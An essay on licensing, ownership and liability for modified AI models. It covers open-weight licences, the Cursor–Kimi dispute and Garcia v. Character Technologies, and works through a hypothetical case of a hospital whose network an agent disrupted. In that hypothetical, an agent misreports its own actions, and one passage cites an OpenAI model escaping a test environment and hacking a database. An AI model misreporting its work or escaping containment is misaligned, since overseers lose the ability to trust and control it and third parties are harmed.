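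The contract should replace the duty to return with a duty to delete, and define what the licensee must delete. That clearly includes backups. Merged weights are less clear because they contain the base model, but deleting them would also destroy the licensee's own work unless the contract lets it extract its changes first. A customer of a hosted service needs the provider to promise to delete the customer's training data and tuned model, and preferably to allow a period of continued access while the customer moves elsewhere.

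The bailor's duty to warn is worth including even when the model is free. A developer that has tested how its model behaves after fine-tuning knows things that its licensees don't, and it can share them with little effort. In the hospital case, a notice that the base model misreports its own actions would have helped the licensee more than any promise about ownership.

It is easy to draft a licence that makes the licensee strictly responsible for straying outside the permitted use, as in the warehouse case, but the value of that term depends on how much the licensee can pay. If the licence had banned tests on live hospital networks and made the licensee pay for every loss that followed from a breach, that promise would still be worth no more than the licensee's $20 million.

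Contract terms also don't bind people who never signed, whereas the finance company could sue the auctioneers because it owned the car. If a warehouse goes bankrupt, its customers can ordinarily recover their goods, but a customer whose tuned model is protected only by contract may have to claim alongside other creditors.

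## What do licences and service terms say about modified models?

Property law gives developers and licensees little to rely on, so most of their rights in a modified model come from the licence or, for hosted models, the service terms. Some developers require only that licensees keep a copyright notice. Others require credit, an agreement with their largest commercial users, or protection from lawsuits.

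### Four open-weight licences

The MIT licence is permissive. Its standard grant, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, lets anyone use, modify, merge, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. Copies must include the copyright notice, and the developer gives no warranty. The licence has no term on who owns modifications, so ownership depends on the general law. Because licensees may sublicense, they can release a modified model on stricter terms than they received.

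Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes the licensee the owner of its derivative works and modifications "as between you and Meta". Meta therefore promises not to claim the licensee's work, but the clause gives the licensee no rights against a competitor that copies its adapter. The licensee's ownership is also subject to Meta's ownership of the original model, so a licensee that merges its changes with the base weights owns the changes but not the weights.

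Licensees may train other models on Llama 4's outputs, but the name of any such model they release must begin with "Llama". Llama 2's licence banned using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* notes that Meta lifted this restriction with Llama 3.1. The Llama 4 licence doesn't define "derivative work" and leaves open whether a distilled model is one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used a nearly identical naming clause in an earlier licence but left out the reference to outputs, so that clause covers distillation less clearly.

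Meta can end the licence if the licensee breaks any term, and the licensee must then delete the Llama materials, including any portion of them. That covers a merged file, because it contains the base weights. The licensee probably wouldn't have to delete a separate adapter and would still own it, but would have no permission to run it. The licence lists the sections that survive termination, and the section containing the ownership clause and the indemnity isn't among them. A court might still enforce the indemnity for harm that happened before termination, but the licensee could argue that the indemnity ended with the licence.

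The indemnity requires the licensee to protect Meta against any third party's claim "arising out of or related to" the licensee's use or distribution of the model. Meta supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability for lost profits or indirect and punitive damages under any legal theory. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also requires licensees to tell end users about any known dangers of their systems. The hospital licensee would breach a licence like this one if it knew that its agent could crash live networks and didn't warn its customer.

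Responsible-use licences focus more on restricting harmful uses. The best known are the OpenRAIL licences. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids uses such as giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Derivatives expressly include models trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. On paper, the restrictions can therefore still apply when a student model acquires a capability from the original without containing any of its weights.

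Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that resembles MIT with added conditions for large businesses. A company needs a separate agreement if it sells access to language models in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, and if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Without the agreement, it can't make any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives. Products that embed the model in specific features or a harness don't count as selling access, so a company that sold only the hospital agent wouldn't need the agreement, however much it earned.

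| Term | MIT | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns modifications? | Not addressed | The licensee, as between it and Meta | Not addressed |
| Models trained on outputs | Not addressed | Allowed, but a released model's name must begin with "Llama" | Not addressed |
| Credit | Copyright notice | Notice, "Built with Llama" and the naming rule | Copyright notice, plus "Kimi K3" on screen for very large products |
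| Size limit | None | 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | $20 million a year for groups that sell model access |
| Limits on use | None | Lawful use and Meta's use policy | Lawful use |
| Termination | Not addressed | On breach, with a duty to delete | Not addressed |
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Does the licensee indemnify the developer? | No | Yes | No |

Meta's and Moonshot's size limits work differently. Meta counts users once, on the model's release date, so a company that passes 700 million later needs no new permission. Moonshot's test applies to any 12-month period and counts the whole group's revenue, even if none of it comes from Kimi.

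### What the newest releases use

In 2026 several developers moved their best open-weight models from permissive licences to custom ones. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) notes that the French company Mistral had released that model's predecessor under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Large 4 has an adapted MIT licence, which KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) sums up as free until the licensee sells model hosting. Amazon released Ergo in December under its own licence, whose terms KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls generous but not open source.

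Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026; "Open-source models don't want everyone using them for free any more") reports that the licensing approaches of five Chinese developers have diverged since April. In April, MiniMax banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. Two months later it allowed commercial use of M3 in products earning up to $20 million a year, provided that users display a "Built with MiniMax M3" label and notify the company once. MiniMax counts only the product's revenue towards the limit, whereas Moonshot counts the whole group's revenue.

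Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max requires companies above a $50 million threshold to get permission if they sell model access or make an "AI Work Assistant", which mainly means coding and office software. The licence names Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples and exempts translation and shopping tools. Alibaba seems happy for people to build on Qwen as long as they don't build a large competitor to its own products. It dropped the threshold for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview, so even a small company in either business needs permission.

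Some developers still use permissive licences. Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash use the MIT licence. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek makes its money elsewhere. On the day DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights, it raised the peak price of its hosted version from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens.

It is unclear how many companies the new thresholds apply to. Interconnected called Moonshot's limit "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. But Huxiu notes that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The thresholds mainly affect big cloud companies and won't affect most licensees that fine-tune a model for their own industry.

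### Terms for hosted models

Providers of hosted models can enforce their terms by closing accounts, as OpenAI did with the developer of a bot that imitated Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, describe the case and collect service terms from 2023 to 2025.

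Nearly all of those terms restricted competition, but to different degrees. OpenAI's 2023 terms barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Google's February 2025 terms for its Gemini API forbade developing models that compete with its services, and also banned attempts to extract the weights. Anthropic's consumer terms from May 2024 forbade developing any competing product or service, including any AI model. Microsoft's 2024 terms forbade using its AI services to improve any other AI service, even indirectly, whether or not it competed with Microsoft.

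OpenAI's 2023 wording would probably have let a customer sell a fine-tuned network-testing agent, because the agent isn't a competing model. A ban on competing products is riskier for the customer, because the provider could later launch its own testing agent, and the customer's product would then be forbidden under the same contract. Alibaba's list of named products is narrower and gives licensees a better idea of what is allowed.

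Restrictions on competition don't determine who may use a tuned model, so a customer that wants exclusive use needs the provider to promise not to offer the model, or anything learned from the customer's data, to anyone else. Without that promise, the customer could end up like the bank in McCabe's example, whose data improved a fraud detector that the vendor then sold to the bank's competitors.

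The customer also needs to know whether it can move its work to another provider. An adapter for a closed model is useless without the base model, but a customer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a hosting company's servers can move the adapter to any host that runs the same base, if the first host agrees to hand it over.

A provider's indemnity usually covers customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. If it excludes claims caused by the customer's modifications, a customer that has fine-tuned the model may have to prove that the original would have produced the same output. An indemnity limited to intellectual property does not cover other claims, such as those from injured patients.

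### The Cursor dispute

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2, and a disagreement over credit followed. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) reports that a developer soon found evidence that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The main clue was an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5". VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, and found it identical to Kimi's. The match was weaker evidence than the name, because a company can copy a tokenizer without copying any weights. Du publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees.

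Kimi K2.5's licence was the MIT licence with one extra condition. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name, according to the wording Moonshot introduced with Kimi K2, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. Rude Vulture's *AI Coding Agent Caught Slapping Their Name* puts Cursor's revenue at more than $2 billion a year, an average of more than eight times the threshold each month.

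Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor executive Lee Robinson said roughly 25% of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's share was therefore far larger than the hospital licensee's, but this did not rebut the complaint. The condition applied to products that used Kimi "or any derivative works thereof", with no exception for licensees that did most of the training.

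Cursor had a better answer in its contract with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. In *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, deepakness recounts that Moonshot's early posts disappeared and that Moonshot announced Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". WhyOps quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger, who still called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi from the start.

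So it isn't clear that Cursor broke any licence. The partnership may have replaced the public terms, in which case the duty to display Kimi's name may not have applied. Moonshot's head of pretraining apparently didn't know about the arrangement, which suggests that outsiders can't judge compliance from the public licence alone. The K3 licence addresses this situation by exempting anyone who uses the model through a certified partner from both the separate agreement and the duty to display the model's name.

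### Are the restrictions enforceable?

Henderson and Lemley think that many of these terms would fail in an American court. Their argument begins with copyright. An open-source licence gives people permission to copy something on certain conditions. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission, and the owner can sue them for infringement even if they never agreed to a contract. But if copyright doesn't protect model weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the developer can't sue for infringement when someone breaks the conditions.

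The developer could instead try to rely on copyright in the software that runs the model. That software is probably protected, but users can run the same weights with other software. Claiming that the weights store copyrighted training data would be a worse option, because authors and publishers are trying to prove the same thing when they sue AI companies.

If copyright does not protect a model, its developer needs a contract to enforce the licence terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has to accept by clicking, but not terms that are only posted on a website. Meta asks people to click to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official pages. But other people upload copies elsewhere, sometimes without the terms, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

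Even a valid contract can be unenforceable under pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law governs contracts, and the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. It can do so even for material that copyright doesn't protect, since a company could otherwise use a contract to recreate the monopoly that Congress refused it.

Two cases show how copyright law could pre-empt a developer's contract terms. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act pre-empted the contract claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup rejected a similar claim by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. He objected that X was using mass-market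 terms to create a "private copyright system" over material it didn't own.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that a ban on training competitors with a model's outputs is the most vulnerable kind of term because it closely resembles Genius's claim. Courts might also refuse to enforce it because it restricts competition. Naming rules for modified models are also vulnerable because they control copies and derivatives. Restrictions on harmful uses are more likely to be enforced. For example, a ban on using a model to impersonate people protects something other than the right to copy, and judges have good reasons to enforce it.

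There are several replies, some of which Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. Many American courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision which held that a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it binds only its parties. Only a minority of courts clearly reject this approach. Meta's licence sends disputes to California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and Henderson and Lemley say only that this circuit "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach.

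A promise to pay also tends to survive pre-emption, which should help developers that charge large licensees. Moonshot's clause is a mixed case because it requires large sellers of model access to reach an agreement with Moonshot first but doesn't set a price. Moonshot could refuse, so a court might treat the clause as a way of excluding competitors. A negotiated deal should be much less likely to be pre-empted, since Alsup distinguished X's terms from a bargain between sophisticated companies.

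The argument is also about American law. A Chinese court could protect weights under unfair competition law, as the Beijing court did for Douyin, without deciding whether a licence was valid.

A term can be useful even if nobody tests it in court. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce such restrictions. Yet Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that in August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, confirmed that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which included technical support and early access to the next model. A cloud company may sign to get these benefits, whatever it thinks of the licence.

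California's AI Transparency Act also relies on licences. According to Henderson and Lemley, it requires some developers to make licensees preserve a hidden label in AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the labelling must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but revocation doesn't delete weights the licensee has already downloaded. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly rather than depend on private terms that may not be enforceable.

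Their argument is much weaker against the clauses that matter most after an accident. Pre-emption is a weak objection to an indemnity, because an indemnity is a promise to pay for other people's claims and has little to do with controlling copies. The ownership clause is also safe, because if the developer has no property in the weights, it couldn't have claimed the licensee's modifications anyway.

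### What the terms would do in the hospital case

None of these clauses binds the hospital or its patients, because they never agreed to give up their claims against the developer, the licensee or the customer. An "as is" clause may stop the licensee from suing the developer over a faulty model, but an injured patient can still sue. The hospital also can't normally enforce a term that forbids dangerous uses, unless the companies meant to give it that right.

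The choice of licence does affect how the companies divide the damages. Under MIT or Kimi K3 terms, the developer has no indemnity and can recover from the licensee only what general law allows. With joint and several liability and the 70/30 split assumed earlier, it would pay the victims $100 million and could seek $70 million from the licensee. A Llama-style indemnity might raise that to the full $100 million, although American courts often want very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness, and some laws limit such indemnities. The difference hardly matters here, because the licensee has only $20 million.

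If each company owes only its own share, the indemnity can reduce what the victims recover. Without it, they get $30 million from the developer and $20 million from the licensee, for a total of $50 million. With a fully enforceable indemnity, the developer can claim its $30 million back from the licensee, which also owes the victims $70 million. If the two claims rank equally in the licensee's bankruptcy, each gets 20 cents on the dollar, so the developer collects $6 million and the victims collect $14 million. The victims' total falls to $44 million, even though they never signed the indemnity and it didn't reduce what they were owed.

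The customer might also owe the developer an indemnity. Under Meta's licence, anyone who uses any portion of the model agrees to the terms, and people who receive it inside a finished product are exempt only from the 700-million-user rule. If a similar licence applied to the hospital agent and the customer ran the weights on its own machines, the developer could argue that the customer had also promised to cover its losses. That promise could be worth far more than the licensee's if the customer is a large company. The customer would reply that it bought a security product and never agreed to indemnify the developer of a model inside it. Its defence would be stronger if the agent ran on the licensee's servers, because the customer would never have received the weights.

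A developer worried about a licensee's ability to pay could require insurance, but neither Meta's licence nor Moonshot's requires it. Such a condition would be hard to check when thousands of strangers download the weights. It would be more practical in a negotiated contract, where the developer can ask for proof of cover before supplying the model.

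## When is the original developer liable in American tort law?

The hospital and its patients never agreed to the licence, so they would have to sue the developer in tort, mostly under rules state courts have built case by case. They have good reason to try because the licensee can pay only a fifth of the losses. American software companies have mostly escaped liability, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that AI has no general exemption. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, so the victims would probably claim negligence first.

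### Does the developer owe strangers a duty of care?

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*. Under a similar test from Florida's Supreme Court, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others owes them a duty of care if he or she is in a position to control the risk. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this test to a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

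The developer could object that it gave up control by publishing the weights. But it controlled the risk until then, and the victims can argue that publishing them was careless.

The duty is narrower for financial losses than for injuries. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law only occasionally requires people to avoid causing purely economic or emotional harm. Suppose $40 million of the losses come from patients' injuries and $60 million from the hospital's cancelled operations and emergency computer work. The limit wouldn't affect the patients' injury claims, but the hospital might have to show that the agent damaged its property, and a court may not count a scrambled database as property damage. If the hospital's claim failed, a developer that owed only a 30% share would pay $12 million instead of $30 million.

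### Does it help that the model was free?

Developers of open-weight models often present them as gifts to the public. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that any special immunity for such gifts relies on a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. He accepts that open releases can benefit the public, but thinks donors should still have to take care. His earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares donated code with donated food and blood. He writes that at common law, whether a donation was charitable made no difference to liability.

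The best reply also comes from the history of donations. As Choi acknowledges, legislatures stepped in to protect donors. Under the federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996, someone who gives apparently wholesome food to a charity in good faith is liable only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Open-weight developers could ask for similar protection, arguing that they would otherwise stop releasing models. That is a good argument for legislation, but it gives a court little reason to create an exemption on its own.

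The food comparison is also less damaging to the developer in the hospital case than it first appears, because the licensee changed the model. The developer resembles someone who donates flour rather than soup, and who should answer for contaminated flour but not for what the baker adds.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to treating every AI system as either open or closed, and the details of a release do affect whether it was careful. A developer that publishes its safety tests along with the weights gives licensees a chance to avoid known faults that each would otherwise have to rediscover.

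### What would a careful developer have done?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand described carelessness with a simple formula. In its usual modern form, a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much the precaution would lower the chance of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose the developer could spend $1 million testing how its model behaves after fine-tuning for network work and warning licensees about the results. If this lowered the chance of a $100 million accident by two percentage points, it would prevent $2 million of losses on average, and skipping it would be careless. If it lowered the chance by only half a point, it would prevent $500,000 of losses on average, and skipping it would be reasonable.

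Courts rarely have numbers this precise, but the formula shows why the scale of a release matters. A test that is too expensive to justify when a developer supplies one licensee may be well worth its cost when the developer publishes its weights, because it then has to consider accidents across thousands of licensees.

Withholding the weights would also have prevented this accident, but B would then include everything harmless users lost by not having the model. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it can account for a model's benefits, most of which go to people other than the developer.

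The developer may also argue that it couldn't have foreseen what people would do with such a versatile model. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) accepts part of this argument, since the maker of a medical diagnosis tool can predict its harms more easily than the maker of a general-purpose system can. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, are more sceptical. They find it puzzling that a technology's other uses should excuse its provider from responsibility for the harmful ones, and they think generality is a persuasive excuse only when particular factors support it.

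A practical reply to Grimmelmann and Widder is that no single method can block every harmful use of a computer or a generative model without destroying the flexibility that makes it useful. As *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) puts it, a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, warned that if the creators of general tools were liable, only big companies with well-funded lawyers would be able to build them.

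This reply is strong against a claim that the developer should have prevented every misuse. It is much weaker if the victims can identify a specific fault that the developer knew about and could have disclosed. For example, if the developer's own tests had shown that the base model misreports its actions, the developer could have warned licensees without making the model any less general.

The victims need to show that the developer should have expected harm of this general kind, not that it should have predicted the exact accident. Network testing is an obvious use for a model that can write code. Ramakrishnan describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. After that incident, developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to interfere with the wrong computers.

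### Does the licensee's mistake let the developer off?

Even if the developer was careless, the victims must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Suppose the agent reported that it had stopped scanning the hospital's network when it hadn't, and the operator believed the report. A warning about false reports might have led the licensee to add an independent check. But if the licensee would have ignored the warning, the developer's failure to warn didn't cause the harm.

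If the claim is that the developer shouldn't have released the model at all, the developer could argue that the hospital would probably have suffered the same accident anyway, because the licensee might have built nearly as good an agent on a rival's base model.

The developer can also argue that the licensee's later mistake broke the causal link. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* limits this defence. If a party's conduct was negligent partly because someone might act in a certain way, that person's act doesn't relieve the party of liability.

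If the licensee forgot to confine the agent to the machines under test, that would be an ordinary mistake a developer should expect, so a court could hold both companies liable if the developer's carelessness also contributed to the harm. The developer would have a much better defence if it had warned the licensee about a specific fault and the licensee had knowingly sold the agent without fixing it.

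A deliberate attack by the customer would be even harder to blame on the developer, because courts are more willing to treat an intentional crime as breaking the causal link. But the developer could still be liable if the victims showed that it was careless because it had made such attacks easy, since the attack would then be the danger it should have guarded against.

### Is a model a product?

The hospital could try to avoid having to prove carelessness by suing under product liability law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product mainly as a tangible thing distributed commercially. Other things can qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software qualifies.

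Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, found that the same gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another (article introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026).

Courts often look at what caused the harm. They don't usually treat ideas or words as products, but they may treat the software that delivers them as a product. In a Florida case that the *Garcia* court discussed, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim was about its design, not any ideas it expressed. The hospital has a similar argument. Its computers failed because the agent sent them commands, not because somebody read and believed what the agent wrote.

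That argument works better for the finished agent, which the licensee sold to a customer, than for the base model, which the developer let people download for free. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability would not apply to many open-source releases for this reason. A court might still hold that the distribution was commercial if the developer used the weights to attract customers for its paid services.

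If the model is a product, the victims must show that it was defective. To prove a design defect, they would often need to propose a reasonable alternative design, such as training the model on data that excluded certain hacking techniques. The Volokh Conspiracy warns that a jury without technical knowledge may wrongly decide that an alternative was feasible. That risk is serious for network testing, because researchers don't know whether a developer can remove offensive hacking skills without damaging the defensive ones.

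Duffourc sees a more basic problem: product law usually examines a product's condition, whereas AI systems behave. She proposes a new category of "risk management defects" for such products. Depending on how courts applied it, the category could bring product liability closer to negligence, since both would examine how well the company handled a risk.

### What if the licensee changed it?

Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, which many states have adopted, applies when the seller expects a product to reach the user "without substantial change" and it does. Two cases from New York's highest court show how this requirement can affect a manufacturer whose customer alters a machine.

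In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand when he reached through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable, even if the alteration was foreseeable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed. The same court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about such an alteration, even if the alteration rules out a claim about the machine's design. Many other states are more willing than New York to hold manufacturers liable for foreseeable alterations.

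A licensee that trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests looks like the factory in *Robinson* that cut a hole in the gate. Ordinary fine-tuning is different because the developer invited it in the licence, while that gate's manufacturer hadn't invited anyone to cut holes in it. So even in New York, the victims could rely on *Liriano* to argue that a developer that encourages fine-tuning should warn people about its known side effects, including the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause.

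The extent of the licensee's changes is a poor guide to whether they were substantial in the legal sense. The licensee may alter every weight through full fine-tuning without creating the fault that caused the accident, or may create that fault with one line of scaffolding. Replaying the hospital incident on the untouched base model would be more informative than counting changed weights. If the base model fails in the same way, the developer can't easily blame the licensee's changes.

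### The component-maker rule

Section 402A fits a base model awkwardly, since the developer never expected the model to reach the hospital unchanged. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* deals with things that people build into other products, such as engines and switches. It makes a component's supplier liable in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
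- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

A supplier of a sound component is not liable just because a customer used it badly. The *Restatement*'s commentary gives sand as an example of a raw material that can't have a defective design. If suppliers were liable for every bad use, they would have to check the design of everything their customers built.

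The developer in the hospital case would want the court to treat its weights as a raw material, like sand. The base model's poor performance at network testing wouldn't count against the developer, because nobody promised that the model could do that work. A tendency to report actions that the model hadn't taken would be more serious, because the component had that fault before the licensee changed it. The victims would still have to show that the fault contributed to the disruption.

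Plaintiffs would probably fail to show that the developer participated in the integration, because it only published a file. They might succeed if the developer had lent engineers to the licensee, designed the agent's tools or fine-tuned the model on its own servers to the licensee's specifications.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia*, a federal court applied the component-maker rule to Google. Sewell Setzer III was 14 in April 2023 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and other roles. He became deeply attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

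The founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left that November and launched their own chatbot service about a year later. Garcia alleged that engineers at Google had first built the model behind the app, and that Google later provided cloud services and chips that the app needed to run. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model, and Google rehired the founders.

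On 21 May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the component-maker claim. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, which was enough at this stage. The court held that Google wouldn't have been a supplier if the app had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. It compared this with an earlier case in which drug companies weren't component suppliers merely because generic manufacturers copied their labels.

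The court then considered whether Google had substantially participated in the integration. It pointed to Google's cloud services and chips, and contrasted Google's role with that of a car seat maker in another case. The seat maker had worked with the car maker on the seats' design, but that alone didn't count as substantial participation in integrating them into the car. Finally, Garcia had alleged that the integrated model's human-like manner made the app defective and led her son to read too much into its words.

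The court also allowed a separate claim to proceed, that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its models, and Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. The court distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided terrorists by giving them the same services as everyone else.

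The developer in the hospital case is closer to Twitter than to Google because it offered everyone the same download. But it supplied a model, which goes further than publishing the ideas behind one.

The ruling has limited value as a precedent. A court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google strongly disagreed with the decision and denied creating the app or "any component part of it". In its component-maker ruling, the court also didn't consider whether Character Technologies had changed Google's model enough to relieve Google of liability, which would be a central dispute in the hospital case. Ramakrishnan records that the parties settled *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided what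 Google had contributed.

### The licensee, the customer and "the AI did it"

The hospital has a stronger case against the licensee. The licensee chose the training data, built the scaffolding and sold the agent for testing networks, so it could easily foresee that a mistake might disrupt one. A jury could find the licensee careless for failing to confine the agent to the machines under test.

The licensee is also more exposed under product liability law, because it sold the finished agent. A company that sells a defective product is ordinarily strictly liable even if the defect came from a supplier's component. If the agent counts as a product, the hospital could therefore recover from the licensee for a fault entirely in the base model. The licensee would then have to seek reimbursement from the developer, whose "as is" clause might bar the claim. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims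 Against AI Developers* describes a federal bill under which some companies that substantially modify an AI system would be treated as developers.

The customer may be liable for negligence if it ran the agent on live hospital systems without permission or supervision. It will probably reply that it followed the licensee's instructions.

California no longer allows any of these defendants to argue in their defence that the agent acted on its own. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that other people were at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

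| Argument in the hospital case | Allowed under AB 316? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to scan the hospital, so no company is liable | No |
| The licensee's fine-tuning caused the fault, not the base model | Yes |
| A reasonable developer couldn't have foreseen this kind of accident | Yes |
| The customer ignored the instructions | Yes |

The law stops companies from treating the AI as the responsible party, but it doesn't help the hospital decide which company to blame. A developer can't deny liability because the agent acted autonomously, but it may still argue that the agent's behaviour was too unusual to foresee. Judges will have to decide how much of that argument is really about foreseeability and how much is the autonomy defence in another form. California's 2026 suit against OpenAI won't settle how the law applies to modified models, because it concerns a developer's own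 test agents.

### Is negligence enough?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability because it can apply to conduct that product liability may miss. A developer might fail to protect its weights from theft, use a dangerous model carelessly internally, or release a model that works as designed but is too dangerous to publish. Victims could sue over any of these without showing that they had received a defective product. He also worries that strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful models, because they would pay for the harm without receiving most of the public benefit.

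Ramakrishnan admits that existing negligence law has gaps, including weak protection against financial and emotional harm. He gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer may have no negligence claim, since the loss is only financial. He wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

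That change could help the hospital recover its assumed $60 million in financial losses, since a person who deliberately broke into its network would often be committing a crime. The case would be harder if the agent entered by mistake, because the equivalent human crime usually requires intent or knowledge, and courts would have to decide what to treat as intent in software.

The other gap is proof, because a victim may know that an AI system behaved terribly without knowing which step in its development was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could infer carelessness from a clear malfunction without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

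The proposal works best when one company trained the model, built the product and ran it. In the hospital case, the malfunction might show that somebody was careless, but it wouldn't show whether that was the developer, the licensee or the customer. A jury that inferred carelessness by all three could make the developer pay for the licensee's mistake. The victims would still need evidence of who was at fault, unless the court made each company prove that it wasn't responsible.

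Strict liability is a more direct answer and the best alternative to Ramakrishnan's approach. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil discusses applying negligence, product liability and the law on abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Blasting rock with dynamite is a standard example of such an activity, and companies that do it pay for the damage even if they were careful. Under strict liability, the hospital wouldn't have to search the developer's records for a missed test. It could also recover from a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution and still released something very dangerous.

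However, the rule would be hard to apply to this accident. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. If the licensee could have prevented the disruption by adding one rule to the agent, the developer can argue that the activity was safe enough with reasonable care. Weil's approach is more promising for a model that remains very dangerous even when its licensees are careful.

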